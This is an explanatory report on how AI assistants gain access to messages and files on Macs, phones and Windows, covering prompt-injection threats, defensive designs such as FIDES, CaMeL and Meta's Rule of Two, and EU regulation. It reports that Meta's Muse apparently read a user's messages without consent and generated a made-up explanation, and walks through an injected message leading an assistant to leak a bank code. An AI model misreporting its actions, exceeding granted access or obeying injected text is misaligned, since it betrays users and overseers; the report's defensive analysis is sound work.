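In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin for ChatGPT on the Mac that can search, summarise, draft and send the user's messages. It handles iMessage, SMS and its successor RCS, so it also covers messages from people with Android phones. The user has to grant Full Disk Access, access to contact names and permission to automate other software, according to Deep News' *Is the Mac's Security Promise Broken?*

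OpenAI says the plugin runs locally and does not index all of a user's messages. By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before sending each message, but the user can give a lasting authorisation instead, and scheduled tasks skip the confirmation. OpenAI did not bypass any of Apple's defences, and any Mac developer can ask for the same permissions. But to let ChatGPT summarise a few conversations, the user has to grant access to almost everything stored on the computer.

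In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Meta's Muse had read his private messages without being asked. He said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages to Muse, but later found the connection switched on in Muse's settings. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reviews his claim and the replies to it.

Meta disputed this. Its vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, said that Muse needed both Full Disk Access and its own Messages Connector to read messages, and that Meta did not believe Muse had read them without Aten's consent. Muse had generated a different explanation for Aten, that it had read his notifications, but this seems to be made up.

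In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Manton Reece (2026) describes testing on 30 September whether Meta's account was technically plausible. He added code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox. The app tried to read the Messages database, but macOS blocked it because the app did not have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried going through Terminal, in case Muse had used another app's access. macOS displayed a confirmation prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

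Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce what Aten had described and also found the account confusing. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, with "no other plausible explanation".

A follow-up article by Aten implies that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer points out that this might indicate a security flaw in macOS. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied messages while it had access, since turning off a permission does not delete what an app has already copied. Neither possibility explains why a connection that Aten says he refused was switched on. That setting is part of Muse, so macOS could not have enforced his choice.

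On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that this could also compromise the privacy of anyone those people wrote to. Granting this access would require "very explicit user action". Apple named no company, but Heer thinks the statement was clearly a response to Aten's claim. Apple gave no release date and did not explain how the controls would work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

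Heer also points out that Apple itself exposes other people's messages. By default, iCloud device backups include the user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt. Even if someone turns on full encryption for their own backups, Apple may still be able to decrypt their messages from the backups of people they write to.

### Whether the new controls have shipped

The controls appeared in the second test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November, but Apple had not released them to the public by 6 December 2026. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). To grant full access, the user must choose "Bypass System Protections", click a separate button for each type of data at risk, and enter their password. The settings then show a permanent warning beside the app.

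That is explicit, but it applies only to new requests. Apple says permissions already granted remain in effect, so someone who gave ChatGPT or Muse Full Disk Access in September will keep sharing everything unless they change the setting. Apple also told Reuters that a system update had restricted the accessibility route Muse used, but the same limit probably applies to that restriction. If Apple meant the changes in macOS 27.3, most Mac owners did not have them yet.

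Tsai, a Mac software developer, found that the second test version of macOS 27.3 gave apps no way to request the folders they needed. Developers had to explain to users which settings to change, and a confused user might grant access to everything. The third test version appears to address this with its Private Folders feature, which lets an app request particular folders, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The request also shows the user how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. This number may convey the risk better than a general warning.

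Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that an app could read data without being able to damage it. That would limit what a hijacked assistant could delete or alter, but not what it could disclose.

Viticci thinks the new settings may lead more people to use outside agents, because those who distrust Meta or OpenAI will be able to confine an agent to a few folders. This could benefit each user and still increase the number of assistants that read private messages.

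### Agent features in Windows 11

Windows 11 has a setting called "Experimental agentic features" that lets AI agents such as Copilot work in the user's Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders, according to *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026). The setting is off by default, and users who turn it on can turn it off again in the same place.

This covers only particular folders, whereas Full Disk Access opens the whole disk, but many people keep their bank statements and scanned passports in those folders. The limit seems to apply only to agents that use this feature. An AI program installed in the ordinary way runs under the user's account, where Windows does little to separate one program from another, as the Recall dispute showed.

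### The system's own assistant

The maker of an operating system does not always have to ask for access the way an outside company does. In macOS 27, Apple Intelligence and Siri can use an app's content unless the user excludes that app, according to Heer. Viticci observes that Siri AI has reach comparable to Full Disk Access but does not go through the same steps or appear in the same list, so someone who checks that list to see what can read their messages will miss the Mac's built-in assistant.

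Google and Microsoft have been more cautious in some respects. Gemini's access to notifications was off by default when EFF reviewed it, and Microsoft's agent features are also off by default.

EFF found no clear, single way to control which apps a phone's AI can access. The controls are in several places and cover different things. The table combines EFF's advice for phones with Komando's for computers. EFF's review predates Siri AI, so some of the iPhone settings may have changed.

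| To stop | Change this setting |
|---|---|
| Gemini reading notifications | In Android's settings, revoke notification access from the Google app |
| Gemini using a connected app | In Gemini, open the profile menu, then Apps, and switch the app off |
| Siri writing messages in a chat app | In the iPhone's settings for that app, switch off "Use with Siri Requests" |
| Apple Intelligence on an iPhone | Switch off the whole feature; Screen Time can restrict some parts, such as writing tools |
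| An outside AI app reading a Mac | In Privacy & Security, check Full Disk Access, Screen Recording and Accessibility (or its new names) |
| Agents using files in Windows 11 | Under System, AI components, switch off "Experimental agentic features" |

On some Android phones, the owner can also delete the Gemini app. EFF found no equivalent for Siri, although the owner can stop it from responding to speech. EFF also could not find a way to keep Apple Intelligence out of one iPhone app while using it in others. It wants Apple and Google to add an AI permission for each app, like the one for location. The exclusions in macOS 27 come closer to this, but the user has to know about them and set them up.

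### What the permissions leave out

These permissions all work in much the same way. Once the owner allows an app to read certain data or control certain software, the system allows it every time until the owner changes the setting.

- **The task.** Someone who grants notification access so that an assistant can read messages aloud in the car has also allowed it to read them at midnight for any other purpose. Muse's reminder about Signal is an example of a use the owner did not expect.
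- **The source of an instruction.** The system checks whether the assistant may send a message, but not whether the idea came from the owner or from text a stranger wrote.
- **The destination.** Permission to read a chat doesn't say whether the text may go to the assistant's developer, to a website or into a reply to someone else.

Permissions can still reduce the damage, because an owner who refuses one removes the first condition of the "lethal trifecta", access to private data. But once the owner grants access, the permission does not prevent the other two conditions.

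*Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, argues that allowing an assistant to call an app's action should not mean that every payment, file export or message it requests takes effect immediately.

Suppose the example phone runs Android, and its owner has given the assistant notification access and let it read the screen and answer messages, each for a sensible reason. When the owner asks the assistant about the stranger's enquiry, WhatsApp's chat list is on the screen, showing both the bank's code and the stranger's message.

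The owner has permitted the assistant to read and reply to messages, so it reads both messages. If the model follows the stranger's hidden sentence, it writes a reply containing the code. Android does not block the reply, because sending it requires no permission beyond those the owner granted, and WhatsApp encrypts and delivers it as usual.

The attack can still fail if the model ignores the sentence, the assistant asks for confirmation, or WhatsApp hides its screen. But none of the three permissions the owner granted would stop it.

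More precise permissions like those Apple is testing would not necessarily prevent this theft. Even if the owner restricted the assistant to WhatsApp, it would still see both messages, because both are in WhatsApp. Blocking the assistant's own internet connection, as Tsai does for most apps on his Mac with Little Snitch, would not stop the reply either, because WhatsApp sends it. To prevent the theft while still letting the assistant read and answer messages, a safeguard would have to detect that the code came from the bank and was about to go to someone else.

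## Which permission designs could contain the risk?

The most promising designs use ordinary code to decide whether to allow each action, based on where the information involved came from. In tests by Microsoft researchers, such a design stopped every injected instruction, but the assistant completed only about half of its ordinary tasks, compared with more than four-fifths without protection. The safeguards that Apple and Google have described for their phone assistants are simpler and rely heavily on asking the user.

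### Why Apple puts code first

A deterministic control is a safeguard in ordinary code that acts the same way whatever the model outputs, such as a check that blocks a reply until the phone's owner presses a button. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that tries to recognise malicious messages, depends on a model's judgement, so it may work on one message and fail on a slightly different one.

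In its June 2026 talk for developers, Apple recommends starting with deterministic controls, because their guarantees "are easier to audit and reason about", and then adding probabilistic ones. Its main example of a probabilistic control is spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text mentioned earlier. Apple warns that an attacker could write text that cancels the effect of the marking.

Published tests support this order. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the best probabilistic defence they knew of, in which the model chooses the tools it needs at the start and the rest are removed, 20 succeeded. When code checked each action, none did. In *Optimizing Agent Planning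 for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study in which attackers beat a combination of two probabilistic defences every time, and twelve others about as easily.

A deterministic control can still be inadequate because it covers only the cases its author anticipated. For example, Android's filter for one-time codes runs on every notification but may miss a code in an unusual format.

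### Apple's guidance for developers

Apple distinguishes between injected text that alters the details of an action and injected text that substitutes a different action, and the two need different controls. Limiting which actions a task may take can stop a substituted action. It doesn't stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a message the user did request, so the recipient also needs to be checked.

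Developers who build their own assistant with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add a check that runs before every tool call, once the model has chosen the tool. In Apple's example, an app that orders tea asks the user to confirm each order. If the user declines, the check raises an error and the order is not placed. Because every tool call passes through this check, the developer does not have to protect each place where the model might order something.

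Developers can also change the model's input, for example by putting warning markers around posts from a public feed or replacing personal details with a placeholder. These changes last for only one pass through the model, so the code normally has to reapply them at every step.

Siri AI uses actions from many developers, so Apple assigns the risk labels itself. When an app adopts one of Apple's standard types for an App Intent, the action inherits a label based on its side effects. Apple treats deleting data, sending data out and changing shared content as riskier than most actions. Before an action runs, the system judges its overall risk from the label and the current situation. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it.

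Apple's talk does not give the rules for in-between cases, such as the timer whose label could carry an injected instruction, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often a risky timer would get through.

Apple also limits what Siri can do while a device is locked, since anyone holding the device could talk to it. Each standard type of action has a default rule about whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make the rule stricter for their own apps, but an app with a weaker rule will not build. This protects against someone who has the locked phone, but not against a stranger's message that the assistant reads after the owner unlocks the phone.

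Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, reports a further safeguard, based on a transcription of Apple's question session. Siri AI asks for permission again if it needs new data partway through a conversation. That could interrupt an attack that tries to move from a harmless request to private data, provided the user notices that the new request is odd.

### Android's counterpart

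AppFunctions, Android's equivalent of App Intents, lets an app offer an assistant specific actions, such as creating a note or playing a song. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the connection with Gemini was in a private preview with trusted testers in May 2026.

Android's main protection is to limit which apps may call these functions. Callers need a special permission, and Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describes them as trusted apps with system privileges. A comment in the Android source code published by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, adds that the caller must be on the device's list of approved apps and is subject to the user's control. A newly installed assistant from an unknown developer therefore could not order goods through another app's functions. But these checks do not help if a stranger's message hijacks an approved assistant.

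Google relies largely on the user to contain the risk. InfoQ (2026) reports that users can follow the agent's actions through a live view or notifications and take over manually. They must also confirm sensitive actions such as purchases. It is unclear whether a reply to a stranger would count as sensitive.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A stronger approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. That model, the planner, reads the user's request, while a second model, the reader, processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, and two 2025 systems, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Costa's team at Microsoft, build on it.

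Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can handle the request like this:

1. The planner requests the emails. Code stores them and gives the planner only a name for the stored text.
2. The planner asks the reader whether the emails contain a meeting request. The reader can answer only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format, and code stores these too.
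4. The planner tells the calendar tool to create an event from the stored details, without seeing them.

A malicious email could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar, because the untrusted text supplies the date and the participants. It could not make the planner send a message or open a web page, because the planner never reads the email. Separation therefore prevents an attacker from substituting a different action, but not from altering the details of the planned one.

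CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan as a short program before the system reads any outside data. Code then runs the program, so an attacker cannot add steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python. Using Python makes CaMeL easier for developers to adopt, but some features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

A fixed plan is much harder to write for an assistant that operates apps by looking at the screen, because the planner cannot know in advance what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares branches for different possibilities, such as a cookie notice appearing. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

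Foerster and colleagues report that this design completed 62 (57%) of the 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, given five attempts at each. On the first attempt it completed 31 (28%). An assistant that sends messages or spends money can't safely try five times, so the first-attempt figure is the better guide for a phone.

The separation also left a weakness. A fake notice or button can't add a step to the plan, but it can mislead the reader about what is on the screen and so send the assistant down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of double-checking the reader, but their own attacks got past both.

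### Labelling data by origin

To stop altered details as well, CaMeL and FIDES also track where each piece of data came from. In FIDES, each piece carries two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol:

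{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before each action, code checks the labels against two rules. An action meets the trusted-action rule only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Sending data meets the permitted-flow rule only if every recipient may read the data. FIDES requires consequential actions such as payments to meet the trusted-action rule. Sending data has to meet only one of the two rules, so a user can still choose to share something private.

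Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking. The simple agent in the table uses a single model that reads everything.

| Type of task | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
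| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beats the simple agent by 8 points when both have the checks. The comparison with no checks at all is more relevant to a user deciding whether to accept the protection, and there FIDES loses 34 points. Banking suffers badly because many of its tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules restrict.

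The loss should shrink as models improve. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. But some loss is unavoidable because a user will sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions that someone else wrote.

The finding that no attacks succeeded also may not carry over to real phones. Costa and colleagues marked every type of data used by at least one attack in the benchmark as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled source. On a real phone, someone would have to assign the labels without knowing where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also note that a malicious email could still corrupt the content of a summary, for example by making it empty, unless the rules also required that content to be trusted.

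Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, built a successor called PRUDENTIA. They argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair, because real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted how many tasks each design could finish without approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of the AgentDojo tasks this way. FIDES finished 50% and PRUDENTIA 59%.

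PRUDENTIA does better mainly because its planner has access to the labels and rules and can take them into account. It can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. This saves time, but a user who vouches for a message without noticing a hidden instruction removes the protection from everything that follows.

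In a second test, on simulated websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for any approvals. Attacks hijacked an ordinary agent 15% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and the site. The test's only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the planner to read what strangers wrote. A phone assistant usually has to read messages to be useful, so the AgentDojo results are more relevant to it.

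### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can avoid much of this machinery by removing one of the assistant's abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the idea with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

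- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Email-Bot has all three, so it breaks the rule. The list closely resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third item covers any change, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

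If code removes the third property, the assistant cannot send anything, however convincing the attacker's text is. A diagram of the rule goes too far in labeling every combination of two properties "Safe", because an assistant that reads untrusted text and private data but cannot act might still give its user a false bank alert. The rule's stated aim is only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

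How much the assistant can still do depends on which property the developer gives up. Costa's test gives a rough idea of the loss. The simple agent with checks could no longer take most consequential actions once it had read untrusted text, and its average score fell from 84% to 42%. Counting properties by session also leaves a gap, because text from one session can resurface in another with different abilities, as Apple's timer example shows.

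### Removing secrets before the assistant reads the screen

PerceptFence, the screen filter described earlier, protects a secret whatever instructions the model later follows, but only if its rules recognise it. It removed about 92% of the passwords and personal details in its main test. Negi and Beshane found that it caught only 49% of people's names, because names in ordinary text have no fixed format, while Microsoft's Presidio caught 73%. When they disguised the sensitive text, PerceptFence's rules caught only about 40% of it.

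The 92% figure also leaves out 592 of the 1,560 items that Negi and Beshane planted, because the text-recognition software garbled them before they reached the filter. A model that reads images directly might make out some of these, and the test did not measure whether a filter would catch them.

Negi and Beshane did not measure completed tasks. Their closest measure is the share of useful text the filter kept, which was 93% overall but only 76% on unfamiliar kinds of screen. On those screens, the filter removed all 50 occurrences of the name of the item a support engineer would be asking about. A similar filter on a phone could hide a bank's code from the assistant, but the owner then couldn't ask the assistant to read the code aloud.

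### What a confirmation prompt guarantees

Code can guarantee that a prompt appears and that nothing happens until the user answers, but not that the user understands the question. In Yair's second attack on Gemini, Google's approval requirement was in place, but Gemini registered consent that the user had not knowingly given.

That suggests two conditions for a useful prompt. The user's answer should come through a channel that an attacker's text cannot influence, such as a button that the operating system draws, and not from a model's reading of the conversation. The prompt should also show the exact action, including the recipient and full text of a message. Kolluri and colleagues partly meet the first condition, because code decides when PRUDENTIA asks the user. They leave prompt design to future work and warn that an attacker might manipulate the information shown in the prompts.

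OpenAI tells users to check, before confirming an action, that it looks right and that any information being shared is appropriate. It also has a "Watch Mode" for sensitive websites, in which its agent pauses if the user moves to another tab. Both safeguards depend on the user being able to look at a screen.

Frequent prompts may also cause approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who see security prompts often approve them without careful thought. In their own tests on simulated websites, an agent that asked before every consequential step needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals on average to post one comment or upvote. Someone who gave it ten such jobs a day would see between 10 and 37 prompts.

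Nick Heer used Full Disk Access to avoid prompts, which suggests that people find them annoying but does not show how often people approve something harmful. Kolluri's experiments do not measure that either, because they were based on the assumption that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop injected ones.

The best remedy is probably to ask users for approval less often, and only when it matters. On AgentDojo, adding labels to an agent reduced approvals from 48 to 32 without reducing how many tasks it completed. FIDES needed 19. Apple's risk labels have a similar purpose, although Apple has to balance the annoyance of an extra prompt against the risk of an action it wrongly considers safe.

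### The example phone under three designs

Suppose again that the owner asks the assistant to answer the stranger's enquiry while both messages are on the screen, and that the hidden sentence tells it to include the bank's code in the reply.

With **access permission only**, the stranger still receives the code if the model follows the stranger's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which specific actions are authorised. This design blocks no useful request within the access the owner has granted.

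The assistant could draft replies but require the owner to approve the recipient and text before it sends them. An attentive owner would notice a six-digit code in a reply and decline. An attack could still work if the owner approves out of habit, or if a voice prompt gives only the recipient's name. A stranger can also mislead the owner without the assistant sending anything, for example by making it report a false bank alert. Confirmation adds a step to every ordinary reply and prevents the assistant from answering messages while the owner is asleep.

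**Origin labels.** Code records that the bank and the owner may read the bank's message, and that the stranger and the owner may read the stranger's. A reply that draws on both may go only to the owner:

{bank, owner} ∩ {stranger, owner} = {owner}

The stranger is not in the result, so a strict permitted-flow rule blocks the reply whatever the model has written. A reply based only on the stranger's own message can still go out, and the stranger may influence what it says. The rule also blocks some useful replies, such as telling the stranger when the owner is free, because only the owner may read the calendar.

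FIDES would allow that reply if the planner had decided to send it based only on the owner's request. But this exception could also let the code through if the assistant gave the reader both messages while drafting the reply, because the planner would still have decided without seeing untrusted text. The phone's designers would have to choose between a strict rule that sometimes refuses reasonable requests and a flexible one that depends on the planner giving the reader only the messages it needs.

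| Design | What the stranger can achieve | Useful requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Access permission only | Receives the code if the model obeys | None within the granted access |
| Confirmation before sending | Receives the code if the owner also approves the reply; can cause a false summary | Answering messages unattended |
| Origin labels, strict rule | Cannot get the code in a reply; can influence the reply or cause a false summary | Sharing private details with someone new; following instructions in another person's message |

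Origin labels work only if the assistant receives each message separately. A screenshot of the chat list mixes a bank's messages with a stranger's, so a cautious system would have to treat the whole image as untrusted and readable only by the owner. The assistant then could not send anything based on it. To avoid this, the assistant would need WhatsApp to provide messages individually, perhaps through App Intents or AppFunctions.

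The same problem affects assistants that tap buttons. Code can check a command to send a particular message to a particular person, but a tap at a certain point on the screen might send a message, delete a photo or do nothing. Foerster and colleagues left origin rules out of their design for this reason. Gemini's ability to operate apps without any work from their developers is convenient, but this kind of access is harder to protect than access through specific commands.

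Labels and confirmation can work together. When a reply would give someone information they are not entitled to read, such as the bank's code or the owner's calendar, the phone could ask the owner to confirm it instead of refusing to send it. Other replies would go out without a prompt.

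## Who should decide which assistants get this access?

Someone has to set the terms of every safeguard on the example phone, such as which assistants may read WhatsApp and which replies need confirmation. The phone's owner, the maker of the operating system, the developer of WhatsApp, an employer and a regulator each have some claim to decide, but their interests differ. Apple and Google have their own assistants to promote, and an app's developer may prefer customers to use the app directly.

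### The system maker

The operating system is the best place to enforce a limit, because it supplies the text an assistant reads and carries out its taps. A developer can promise that its assistant won't read Signal messages, but only the operating system can withhold them. Apple and Google can also run security tests that no user could, and can cut off a dangerous assistant on every phone at once.

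This is a strong reason to let a platform's owner enforce the rules, but a weaker reason to let it write them. Heer worries that owners will treat their own products better than their rivals', which is known as self-preferencing. On macOS 27, Siri has access by default unless the user excludes an app, while outside apps have to ask for it. Heer expects Apple to exempt Siri from any new restrictions too, so that even an excellent outside agent would struggle to compete. He notes that Siri has almost the entire market for system assistants on Apple's devices without having outcompeted anyone, and thinks this protection helps explain why it was poor for a decade.

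Heer doesn't believe Apple is restricting Full Disk Access in order to protect Siri. But a rule written for good security reasons can still shut out rivals, and he would rather lawmakers set such rules than leave them to platform owners.

One way to judge a restriction is to check whether it also applies to the system maker's own assistant. Requiring confirmation before a message is sent is useful whoever built the assistant. Apple could reasonably argue that Siri AI needs fewer checks on where data goes, because no additional company receives the data. It could not make the same argument about protection against injected instructions, because researchers hijacked Gemini through a notification even though Google built both Gemini and Android.

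### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has limited the system makers' discretion through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for large platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". Article 6(7) requires the makers of designated operating systems to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same features their own services use, but they may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated offences.

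On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gives security as the reason. Apple says regulators wanted it to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and act across apps without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". It points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

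Apple proposed a controlled intermediary layer called the Trusted System Agent, which would give other assistants the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the Commission, the EU's executive body, rejected this and every other proposal Apple made.

The European Commission disputes this account. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* says that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from releasing Siri AI, and that Apple requested an exemption of more than 18 months instead of offering a concrete plan to comply. The Commission says such an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple's position in a new market.

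Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reports that Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent in November 2025 but had not built it and wanted approval before starting. This helps reconcile the two accounts, because Apple could truthfully say that it had offered a solution while the Commission had no working software to assess.

The idea is sound, since an intermediary could apply rules in ordinary code between the model and the user's data, as the more promising designs do. But its fairness would depend on whether Siri AI also had to go through it, and its safety would depend on details that Apple has not published.

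The Commission and Apple also mean different things by control. The Commission says rival assistants would get access "subject to user consent", which could mean only that the user agrees once to an assistant using a feature. Apple's phrase about ongoing control suggests that the user oversees each action. In the example, the bank's code is stolen from the phone after the owner has consented, so Apple has the better argument on this point. However, Siri AI has the same weakness if its own confirmations fail.

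Apple's position is harder to defend on the Mac, where it planned to offer Siri AI to EU users from the start. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that outside agents can already get very broad access on Macs. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA, but not macOS, so Apple can launch Siri AI on Macs without giving rivals equal access. This suggests that the legal obligation influenced Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from EU iPhones and iPads at least as much as the danger of outside agents did. However, Apple's October promise to tighten Full Disk Access shows that it worries about outside agents on Macs too.

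Apple is also opening parts of iOS on its own terms. Extensions, a feature announced for iOS 27, lets users choose Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok for requests in Siri and Writing Tools, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple AI Privacy Risks in Europe Go Beyond the EU Regulatory Fight*. These assistants reportedly cannot see contacts, messages or photos unless the user agrees for each request. This shows that Apple can build a workable permission for rivals, but the access is much narrower than Siri AI's, so it doesn't settle the argument about equal access.

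Outside experts disagree more about Apple's motives than about the risk. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights called Apple's public statements "very much a lobbying tactic". Michael Veale of University College London compared Apple's privacy model to a Jenga tower that could collapse once other companies' products connect to it. Veale's comparison partly supports Apple, because it implies that Apple would have to redesign its protections to offer equal access.

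By July, relations had improved. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on a conversation between Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. According to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), Apple also began calling the talks constructive in the autumn, but gave no details. The German blog guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027, and suspects that Apple blamed the EU partly because the product was unfinished.

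### Google as judge of its rivals

For Android, the Commission has specified what equal access means. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes a legally binding decision, adopted on 16 July 2026, that covers 11 features. Rival assistants must be able to respond to a spoken wake word, see the screen, run in the background, use the actions that apps offer, and operate apps in a virtual window as Gemini does. Google has to provide most of this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The Commission's equivalent decisions for iOS cover connected devices such as smartwatches and how Apple handles access requests, but not AI assistants.

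In one of the Commission's examples, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the assistant finds the flight number in the user's email and shows it without being asked. To do this, the assistant has to read incoming messages and private mail automatically. If it can only display suggestions, a stranger's message could at worst make it show a misleading one. If it can also send the reply, it meets all three conditions of the "lethal trifecta" without the user doing anything.

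The Commission lets Google restrict five of the 11 features, including this one, screen automation and the use of apps' actions. To use these five, an assistant will need certification that it meets privacy, security and integrity standards. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and must then assess each application within four weeks.

According to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the competition law blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, these five features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a rival. Google, or an authority it approves, will decide who qualifies. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals, and it can revoke a certificate or temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. *Keeping the Gate* warns that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false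 alarms.

This does not fit easily with the Commission's earlier decision on connected devices for the iPhone, which held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that distrust of outsiders was too subjective a reason to exclude them. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones or watches. That would be a good reason to treat them differently, because a stranger's message could manipulate an AI agent into replying, which can't happen with a watch that only displays the message.

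The certification criteria are still vague. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", for example, but there is no agreed measure of this. In Anthropic's tests, one model resisted every attack in one setting and failed more than half the time in another. A certifier would have to specify the task, the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate. If Google published those terms and Gemini's results, its rivals could check whether it was holding them to a higher standard than its own product.

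Google may not add commercial requirements or impose extra "user friction" on other assistants. This seems to mean that it cannot make a rival ask the user before sending every message if Gemini doesn't have to. The rule could make users more or less safe, because Google would have to either add the confirmation to Gemini as well or not require it of rivals.

The Commission will monitor compliance, but outsiders will see less than it originally proposed. The April draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires this only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer argues that this leaves the Commission to find problems largely by itself, when competitors could have spotted them easily.

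In its press release on the decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the European Commission promises "robust safeguards" for privacy and security. But under the Digital Markets Act, Google is mainly responsible for designing them. A competition regulator can require equal treatment, but giving an unsafe assistant the same access as another unsafe one does not make it safe.

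### Apps that refuse

An app's developer knows which screens contain secrets, and can speak for people who never chose the assistant, such as the friends who write to a Signal user. Developers can already refuse some kinds of access:

| Route into the app | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Actions through App Intents or AppFunctions | Not offer them |
| Screen capture on Android | Block it with FLAG_SECURE, which also blocks the user's own screenshots |
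| Accessibility services on recent versions of Android | Hide sensitive parts from apps that do not declare themselves accessibility tools |
| Notifications | Leave the message text out |

Signal's own blocks are blunt because each was designed for something other than AI, and they may also stop screen readers and ordinary screenshots from working. Signal has asked for an official setting that would shut AI agents out of sensitive apps by default, which could avoid those side effects. Until it exists, Signal has to keep finding and closing the routes AI agents could use, one at a time.

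The EU's Android decision lets developers refuse some kinds of access. A rival assistant can use an app's stored data or actions only if both the developer and the user have chosen to share them. For screen automation, however, the Commission's summary mentions only the user's consent, so an assistant might still be able to tap the buttons of an app that offers no actions. Google has less freedom to refuse than other developers, since it must open Gmail, Calendar, Messages and several of its other apps to competing assistants.

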